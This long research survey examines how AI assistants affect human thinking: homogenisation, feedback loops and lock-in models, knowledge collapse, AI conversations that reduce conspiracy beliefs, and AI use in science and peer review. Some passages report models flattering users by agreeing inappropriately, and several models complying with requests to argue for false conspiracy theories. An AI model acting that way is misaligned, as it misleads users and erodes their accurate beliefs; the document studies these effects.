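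People also need some skills to learn others. Liu and colleagues note that a calculator can handle fractions, but a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra. Fan argues that earlier technologies mostly took over routine mental work, so schools could concentrate on more demanding tasks. Students now hand many of those tasks to AI as well. Anthropic analysed 574,740 student conversations with its assistant and found that creating and analysing were the kinds of thinking students delegated most.

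Not everyone needs every skill, but some people have to be able to check AI's work, and they have to learn how. The evidence that beginners learn less with AI is stronger than the evidence that experts forget what they know. If that pattern holds, a profession could appear safe while its experienced members are still working, then struggle to replace them when they leave.

There is little direct evidence on whether assistants weaken people's ability to judge claims. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims more accurately with an AI assistant's help. Their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve over the four weeks, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the assistant declined. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the decline could be because the assistant weakened their judgment or because they grew tired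 of the task.

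## Do shared assistants make people think alike, and can the result become fixed?

An assistant can make each of its users more accurate and still make them worse at finding the right answer as a group. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independent of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 people err, which happens about 2% of the time. Now suppose everyone copies one adviser who is right 80% of the time. Each person is right more often, but the majority is now wrong 20% of the time, because everyone errs whenever the adviser does.

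| How people decide | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges independently | 60% | 98% |
| 20 people copy one adviser, 81 judge independently | 64% | 87% |
| Everyone copies one adviser | 80% | 80% |
| Five equal groups copy five independent advisers | 80% | 94% |

A majority vote becomes less accurate well before everyone copies the same adviser. If 20 of 101 people copy one adviser, they vote as a block, and when that adviser is wrong, the other 81 produce a correct majority only about a third of the time. Spreading people across five advisers restores most of the lost accuracy, provided the advisers make different mistakes.

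In practice, people's mistakes are never fully independent, because they read the same news and went to similar schools. A majority without AI is therefore right less than 98% of the time, so a shared assistant would reduce its accuracy by less. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would beat even a majority of people whose mistakes were independent. The danger is greatest on questions where assistants are often wrong and people would otherwise have disagreed.

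### Better stories that are more alike

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of ideas, wording or opinions across a group. In an early experiment on it, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

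Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, a measure that included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. Writers who had done badly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured variety by turning each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing it with the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase is about a tenth of the range of scores for stories written without AI, which spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also about 5% closer to those ideas than stories by writers without access, so writers seem to have stayed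 near the first suggestion they saw.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories. But the writers in their study earned nothing extra for originality. A novelist competing with thousands of others has a stronger reason to avoid obvious ideas.

Newer experiments have found people converging in their arguments and decisions. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who started with the chatbot mostly kept to its arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Convergence is welcome when two people disagree about how much tax someone owes and one of them is wrong.

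It is less clear whether people remain alike once they stop using an assistant. Doshi and Hauser's participants wrote only one story each, so their experiment didn't test this. In the essay experiment, the pattern held after people lost the chatbot, but only twenty minutes were measured, so this is weak evidence that it lasts. A proper test would compare the unaided work of former users, weeks later, with the work of people who had never had the assistant.

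### How alike are different models?

People who use different assistants may still get similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

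These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that randomly paired answers scored only 0.1–0.2, but most of those pairs were answers to different requests. Two advertisements for a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay about oxygen. They acknowledge in the revised version of their paper that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

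Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison by measuring the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

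Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and about 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made this comparison since ancient Greece, and nobody knows how many would make it if given the same request, so the result doesn't show that the models are less imaginative than people. The researchers ran a small pilot study to find out, but set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

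We therefore can't yet say how much less varied models are than people. Similar metaphors also don't show that models make the same factual mistakes, which is what would affect the accuracy of a majority.

### How a feedback loop works

If models learn from people and people learn from models, a small loss of variety could grow over time:

1. People write text and rate answers.
2. A developer trains a model on this material, and the model learns which words and views are common.
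3. The model produces the common ones even more often than people did.
4. Users adopt some of them in their own writing and opinions.
5. The developer trains the next model on text and ratings that these users produced.

Variety shrinks if steps 3 and 4 remove more of it than people add. For example, if each round keeps 90% of the variety and nobody adds any, 35% remains after ten rounds.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why people might go along with this even if they value their own style. In the model, users know what they want but need time and effort to explain it to the AI. People with common tastes accept the default answer, those with less common tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. Everyone makes a sensible choice, but what people produce with AI is less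 distinctive than what they would have produced alone.

If the next AI model learns from these outputs, unusual results take more effort to get, so more people settle for the default. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenisation "death spiral". But in their model, people who dislike the result can explain what they want in more detail or stop using AI, so variety may fall and recover in cycles. The researchers recommend making it easier for users to tell an AI what they want. Their model assumes that tastes stay the same, so it leaves out the possibility that people come to prefer what the AI usually gives them.

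### A bias that grows between people and AI

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested part of such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In their face-judging task, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

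New participants then did the task with this system. They chose "more sad" for 49.9% of the groups of faces before working with it and 56.3% while working with it, rising to 61% by the end. They gave each answer before seeing the system's judgment of the same faces, so they had learned the bias rather than just copied it. But they were still using the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have lasted after they stopped.

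The bias did not grow when it passed only between people. Participants who had seen the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not clearly different from the first group's rate. People who then worked with these participants' answers did not become more biased.

Glickman and Sharot also investigated why the AI system exaggerated the bias. When they trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. But when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every group as sad. The random answers were unrelated to the faces, so the system's best strategy was to always choose the more common answer, which was right 53% of the time. Amplification may therefore be worst where people's judgments are inconsistent.

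People's bias increased less when the researchers told them the AI's answers came from another person. According to the paper, people who work with an accurate system become more accurate, so the loop can also spread good judgment.

The experiment covered only part of the loop, from people to AI and back to people, and did not train another system on the last group's answers. It also used an image classifier and a task that gave people hardly any time to think. People using an assistant can ask for its reasons or check other sources, although many don't.

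### When could a false belief become locked in?

Lock-in is a state in which beliefs reinforce themselves so strongly that new evidence no longer changes them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could arise from an honest mistake about where evidence comes from. In the paper's mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate the same number. Users keep taking their own measurements, each with some random error. The assistant combines the users' beliefs and tells everyone the result, which users then combine with their own measurements.

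Users assume that the assistant's view is independent of their own, although it already includes what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report back with too much confidence, which the assistant passes on to everyone. Let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the assistant's. A weight of 1 means accepting the stated confidence in full. Lock-in occurs if

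(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies recycled confidence on each round trip from users to the assistant and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so recycled confidence is 6.7 times as large after ten round trips. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they count for less and less. With both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so only 12% of the recycled confidence remains after ten round trips, and users eventually find the right answer.

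Fresh data alone therefore can't break the loop in this model, because users above the threshold never stop collecting it. To break the loop, users would have to discount the part of the assistant's view that came from them. Developers could help by giving less weight to text and ratings that earlier models influenced.

The mathematical result shows that the group's belief will not settle on exactly the right number, but not how far off it will be. Early measurements have the most influence, and the random errors of 100 people partly cancel out, so the group might end up nearly right but far too confident. A large error is more likely if people share a bias from the start.

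Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 users the weights need to be only a little over 0.1. But this assumes that the assistant adds up all the users' confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to give the assistant's view more than full weight. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

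They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each holding an opinion taken from an internet debate forum. Another copy acted as a trusted authority, summarising everyone's opinions and reporting back. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers instructed the copies to consult the authority and update their views, and gave them no new evidence. The results show how these models behave under those instructions, and real people may be more stubborn.

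### Signs of a loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for a feedback loop in actual use by analysing about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection covering a year of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

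The researchers then checked whether the trend changed when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically clear.

A sudden change after an update suggests that the new version affected what people wrote, or at least what they used it for. The change doesn't show that the new version had learned from users influenced by the old one, which the loop also requires. People may also hold varied opinions that they never mention to a chatbot. Qiu and colleagues treat the findings as early evidence and say they don't yet know why variety fell.

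None of this shows that anyone's beliefs have become fixed. To show that, researchers would have to give people good contrary evidence and find that it no longer changed their minds. In the covert persuasion research by Velez and colleagues, most of the shift in opinion about social media had faded nine weeks later. But those participants had stopped receiving slanted answers, whereas a feedback loop would keep supplying them. In the position paper *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that early intervention may still reverse the dangerous outcomes they expect from AI's hidden influence on ideas.

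### Could good advice erode shared knowledge?

Feedback can do harm even if every answer an assistant gives is accurate. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand shares and bonds, but also her own plans and how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both kinds together, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. A programmer who finds the cause of a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system, but if she posts the solution online, thousands of others can use it.

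AI that gives accurate personal advice reduces her reason to make the effort. She loses little, but everyone else loses what she would have contributed. In simplified notation, the model describes shared knowledge as

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + g × E) + c

Here X is how precise shared knowledge is, E is the total effort people put into learning, g is how much shared knowledge each unit of effort produces, and c is how quickly knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

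Suppose c is 0.5 and people's effort adds 1 unit in each period. Shared knowledge then holds steady at 1, because 1/(1 + 1) + 0.5 = 1. If AI permanently halves their effort, shared knowledge falls but settles at about 0.78. For knowledge to collapse, effort has to keep falling as knowledge falls. This can happen in the model because people with less general knowledge also gain less from learning about their own situation.

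In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for learning shrinks. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, better AI still reduces shared knowledge, but there is no tipping point. If it cuts effort by more than 4%, shared knowledge can fall below a critical level and then disappear, and if the AI is accurate enough, it disappears whatever its starting level. The analysis is purely theoretical and does not estimate how strongly real people respond. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) also stresses that collapse is conditional, and that professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties could sustain people's effort.

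Other assumptions in the model also make collapse more likely. Personal advice has no value in the model without general knowledge, but a patient who knows no medicine can benefit from being told to see a doctor today. The basic version assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge, but real assistants explain how bonds work as well as recommending which to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their main results still hold if AI helps people pool knowledge, as long as this benefit is not too strong. If AI makes its own discoveries, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though better personal advice still lowers it. They consider such discoveries most plausible where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematical proofs.

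In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical generations that never overlap. Real communities include older people who can pass on what they know and others who simply like learning. She argues that including them would change the model's main results about when knowledge is stable.

Some evidence supports the first part of the process. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, calls this evidence suggestive. The fall in activity may exaggerate the loss, since many of the missing questions could already have answers. The lasting damage would come from new problems that people solve privately and never write up.

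The most striking proposal is to limit the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after a temporary ban that gives people time to rebuild shared knowledge. This would certainly harm anyone who needed good advice, to prevent a collapse that depends on quantities nobody has measured. Other remedies are easier to defend. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps. Professions can require training, and employers or websites could pay people for useful contributions, which would give them a personal reason to keep learning even when AI advice is available.

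### One assistant or many?

Varied AI models could also weaken a feedback loop, but only if they learn from different sources. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled people who each start with one piece of evidence, then revise their beliefs by listening to their contacts and to an AI system that learns from the population's beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the best belief they could reach is the average of all the original evidence.

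A large, close-knit group can pull the result away from that average because its members keep repeating one another's views. An AI system that updates quickly picks up those views and sends them back to everyone. When it is uncertain who listens to whom, some reasonably broad set of ways to weight the system's training data reliably improves on having no AI, but only if the system updates slowly enough.

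Separate systems that each learned from people who knew a particular topic improved beliefs in every case the researchers considered. Replacing them with one general system made beliefs worse on at least one topic. In practice, a medical assistant and a legal assistant may share the same underlying model, so using both doesn't guarantee two independent sources. The researchers' model also allows no new evidence after the start, so it leaves out the main advantage of frequent updates. For example, a slow-updating assistant could keep recommending a drug after doctors had learned that it was dangerous.

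Users and companies can get more variety from existing models by changing the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so such instructions may mostly spread answers across ideas the models already produce.

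### Could personalised assistants divide people instead?

Assistants that adapt to each user might push people's views apart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user made all 14 models they tested more likely to agree inappropriately. If an assistant's answers increasingly reflect what each user already thinks, two people could ask the same question and end up disagreeing more than before.

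Long use can also change the positions a model takes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after conversations or reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 55% of cases. Grok 4's shifted in 27% of cases after it read long political texts. But when GPT-5 did its own research on political topics, its position shifted in under 2% of cases. Geng and colleagues did not test whether users' opinions also changed, so their results show only how people using the same model could hear different views from it.

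Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one big echo chamber with many small ones. Their own formula suggests that the small ones are harder to lock. When 100 users share an assistant, it is enough for each side to give the other's view a weight of little more than a tenth. With one user and one assistant, N − 1 is 1, so λ₁ × λ₂ must exceed 1, and at least one side must give the other's view more than full weight. A user in a delusional spiral might meet that condition, but most people probably don't.

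If fragmentation meant that each of the 101 voters had an assistant that simply confirmed their first guess, their mistakes would remain independent, and the majority would still be right 98% of the time. But about 40 voters would be surer of the wrong answer and harder to persuade in a discussion.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the best direct comparison so far, suggests that ordinary assistants bring people's views closer together. Making the chatbot more sycophantic cancelled this effect but did not leave people clearly further apart than without a chatbot. But Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme, so stronger personalisation could still divide people on subjects they care about.

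Both effects could occur at once, because assistants can supply the same ideas to everyone while taking each user's side in personal matters.

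## Can assistants improve what people believe and how they reason?

Conversations with AI can make people's beliefs more accurate, even on subjects where they have long resisted correction. The best evidence concerns conspiracy theories. The evidence that assistants improve reasoning is weaker, because most studies measure what people believe or produce with AI's help rather than how well they reason afterwards.

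### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often assumed that conspiracy theories meet an emotional need, such as for certainty or control, and that facts therefore rarely change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. They then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model.

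The conversation reduced participants' belief in the conspiracy theory by about 20%. They also became slightly less likely to believe other conspiracy theories, which the AI had not discussed. The 20% reduction was just as large ten days and two months later, whereas the political persuasion that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured faded much faster.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the main results held. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the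 political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The method also works on beliefs tied to politics and prejudice. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, and those who were most convinced changed their minds the most. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found that a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved attitudes to Jews among people whose attitudes had been unfavourable.

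New conspiracy theories are harder to rebut because little evidence is available yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Discussing the theories with an AI reduced belief in them by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI more often urged caution and asked people what would change their minds.

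It is less clear whether such conversations make people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. When someone else tried to kill Trump two months later, people who had talked with the AI about the first attempt were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

### Why the conversations work

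To find out what makes the conversations effective, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
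| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly made a difference, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, so most of the benefit doesn't require a back-and-forth exchange.

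People don't seem to have changed their minds just because they trusted a machine. The conversations worked well on people with little trust in AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was human. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could be as effective as the AI if they had the same evidence, but few people know enough about every theory a believer might bring up.

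The effect varied a lot from person to person. In the second experiment, 23% of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the full conversation. Most of the others still believed it, though often less firmly.

Presenting facts may not be the only way for a chatbot to weaken a belief. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot that prompted believers to reflect on their uncertainties also weakened their conviction.

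### The same method can spread falsehoods

People can rarely check facts in the middle of a conversation, so false claims can be just as persuasive as true ones. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talked with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory, which was almost always false, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

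Telling the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. Some harm remained, partly because the model could mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

The effect also depends on developers' choices. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16–23 points.

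A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed their effect. People also seemed more careful about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after arguments for it.

### Checking claims and helping groups deliberate

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to correct people, but ordinary users depend on what an assistant does without such instructions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to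 repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

A correct answer only helps if the user believes it. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans checked claims about climate change with ChatGPT, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to give higher credibility ratings. The people who most need correcting may therefore be the hardest to convince. Users can also trust an assistant for bad reasons. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong.

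Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily teach someone to judge new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it. Other methods often fail at this too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites an hour of in-person training in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

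AI might also help groups reason together. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that people who discuss politics in well-run forums learn more about the issues and become more moderate. But citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, because they need trained staff to run and summarise the discussion. AI could summarise thousands of contributions, translate between languages and identify where people agree.

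Much of the evidence for these benefits comes from forums run by people, so AI versions may not work as well. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, which could make a group look more united than it is. They want AI to support the discussion but have no part in the decision.

### The Bocconi trial

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Bocconi University in Milan that compared giving students an assistant with teaching them to reason. The trial randomly assigned 13 classes, with 1,053 first-year students in total, to get access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training was a short game in which students learned to explain why one thing leads to another and to say what would prove them wrong. Students who didn't get the training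 played a similar game that didn't teach these skills.

Everyone then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how the university shop could reach more former students. Master's students graded the answers from 1 to 5, using detailed criteria.

ChatGPT raised students' grades by 0.86 points, from an average of about 2.09 without ChatGPT or training. It also made their answers more like those of three experts. Better logic and more ideas explained about half of the improvement. ChatGPT had no clear effect on how varied the students' ideas were, whereas GPT-4 made stories more alike in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

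Training had almost the opposite effects. Trained students explained their reasoning better and came up with ideas that differed more from their classmates', but their grades didn't improve. Graders tended to give lower marks to unusual answers. Students with both ChatGPT and the training got about the same grades as students with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas were about as varied as those of students with training alone.

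The researchers conclude that people will still use a reasoning skill when they have an assistant. This is encouraging, but the students had just finished the training and had been told to use it, so the trial can't show whether they would still use it a month later. There were only about three classes in each condition, so differences between classes could also have affected the results. Renda notes in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas* that the task was particularly well suited to a language model.

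OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, was closely involved. Two of the 12 authors list it as an employer, a third worked there when she contributed, and a fourth was a paid contractor. OpenAI writes in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". But the researchers did not track how students used it, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether students learned anything or just got better answers.

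*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial that measured learning, with 42 instructors and 7,200 students. Instructors chose how to measure learning before they knew whether their course would get the AI. The AI improved learning, but instructors had designed the support for their own courses, so the result is weak evidence of what students learn from an ordinary assistant.

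### Were earlier alarms about technology wrong?

Sceptics point out that people have worried about new ways of handling information since ancient times. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. People probably did memorise fewer long texts once they could write them down, but few would now give up writing to get that skill back.

The effects of television seem to depend on what people watch. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) compared American children whose cities got television at different times, and found no sign that watching it before school age lowered their later test scores. But Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) found that Italians who had early access to Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels as children did worse on cognitive measures as adults. Early access also made people more likely to vote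 for his party.

The claim that search engines weaken memory became narrower as researchers tested it. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) had people type trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would save their entries remembered less than those who thought it would erase them. In another experiment, people were better at remembering where they had saved information than what it said. In 2018, a large replication project failed to reproduce a different result from the 2011 paper, that hard questions make people think of computers. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well if they have reason to think the computer will keep it. These results suggest that people choose what to memorise, but don't show that search engines damage memory in general.

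Assistants may have broader effects than search engines because they can take over judgment as well as memory. S. Shyam Sundar, a researcher on the study McVerry describes, says that no earlier machine could hold an unscripted conversation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* predicts that AI systems will also run experiments or reorganise archives without constant human direction. People would then have fewer chances to notice mistakes.

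The history is a good reason to doubt predictions of general mental decline, but it can't show that assistants are harmless. The difference can also be an advantage, because an assistant that answers a believer's own arguments is better at changing their mind than a list of facts.

### What separates helpful from harmful use?

Accuracy matters most when people take facts on trust. When they want to learn, how much of the thinking the assistant leaves to them also matters. In the Turkish school experiment, hints were safer than answers. But someone who only wants to know whether a rumour is true can reasonably ask for the answer.

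The assistant also has to disagree with users when they are wrong, and the researchers in the conspiracy theory experiments made sure that it did. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may get a very different reply outside an experiment, especially since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree inappropriately more often with users who seem closed to disagreement.

Users benefit more if they want to be corrected, but an assistant that disagrees when it should can probably also help many who didn't ask. Costello and colleagues found that the conversations worked better on more open-minded people (by 3.7 points for each standard deviation), but people one standard deviation below average in open-mindedness still changed by about 12 points. The researchers measured open-mindedness after the conversation, so being persuaded could have affected how people described themselves.

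### How can an average benefit hide harm?

Suppose an assistant makes 990 people's beliefs 2 points more accurate and 10 people's beliefs 50 points less accurate. The average still improves by about 1.5 points, so a trial that reported only the average would look like a success, even though 10 people ended up much worse off.

A trial may also miss rare harm. If an assistant seriously misled one user in 2,000, a trial the size of Bocconi's would have about a 59% chance of including nobody affected. Experiments with a few thousand people can therefore show a benefit without ruling out the kind of harm that psychiatrists see in a few patients.

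Average grades can also miss a loss of variety, because graders usually judge each answer separately. A shop that needs ten new ideas gains little from a hundred good versions of the same one. ChatGPT did not clearly reduce variety in the Bocconi trial, but the graders' preference for conventional answers shows how such a loss could happen. If schools and employers reward the expected answer, people have more reason to ask an assistant for it than to look for a different one.

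## Are the people who build and govern AI affected too?

Most experiments on epistemic effects have recruited students or paid volunteers, but the safety argument also depends on the effects reaching people who make decisions about AI. Scientists, AI developers and politicians use assistants, and some ask them for judgments as well as drafts. In experiments, experts also follow wrong AI advice, though usually less often than beginners. There is much less evidence that using assistants has changed any decision about AI.

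### Scientists and AI developers

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half used AI every day and that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that for 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

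Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. It is partly reassuring that they check, but a growing backlog gives them a reason to check less. The survey didn't measure how many errors they missed. The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

Chat records give a better idea of what scientists ask for. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. In about 23% of the messages about ideas, they asked it to propose the research question, according to a Chinese summary, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). More than a quarter used it to assess manuscripts,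 according to 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026).

The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat. They chose to join the plan, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most academics.

AI developers have even more output to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) worked six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees therefore build tools to monitor the agents and have to choose what to read, though the figures don't show whether they choose well.

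### The reviewers of AI research

The best evidence on AI researchers' own judgment comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers reviewed more than 24,000 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied two sets of rules for reviewers, one that banned language models entirely and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing the reviewers' own writing, but not for judging the work.

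Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those banned from using language models said they had used one. Of those under the looser rules, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 15% had used a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. One reviewer said they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

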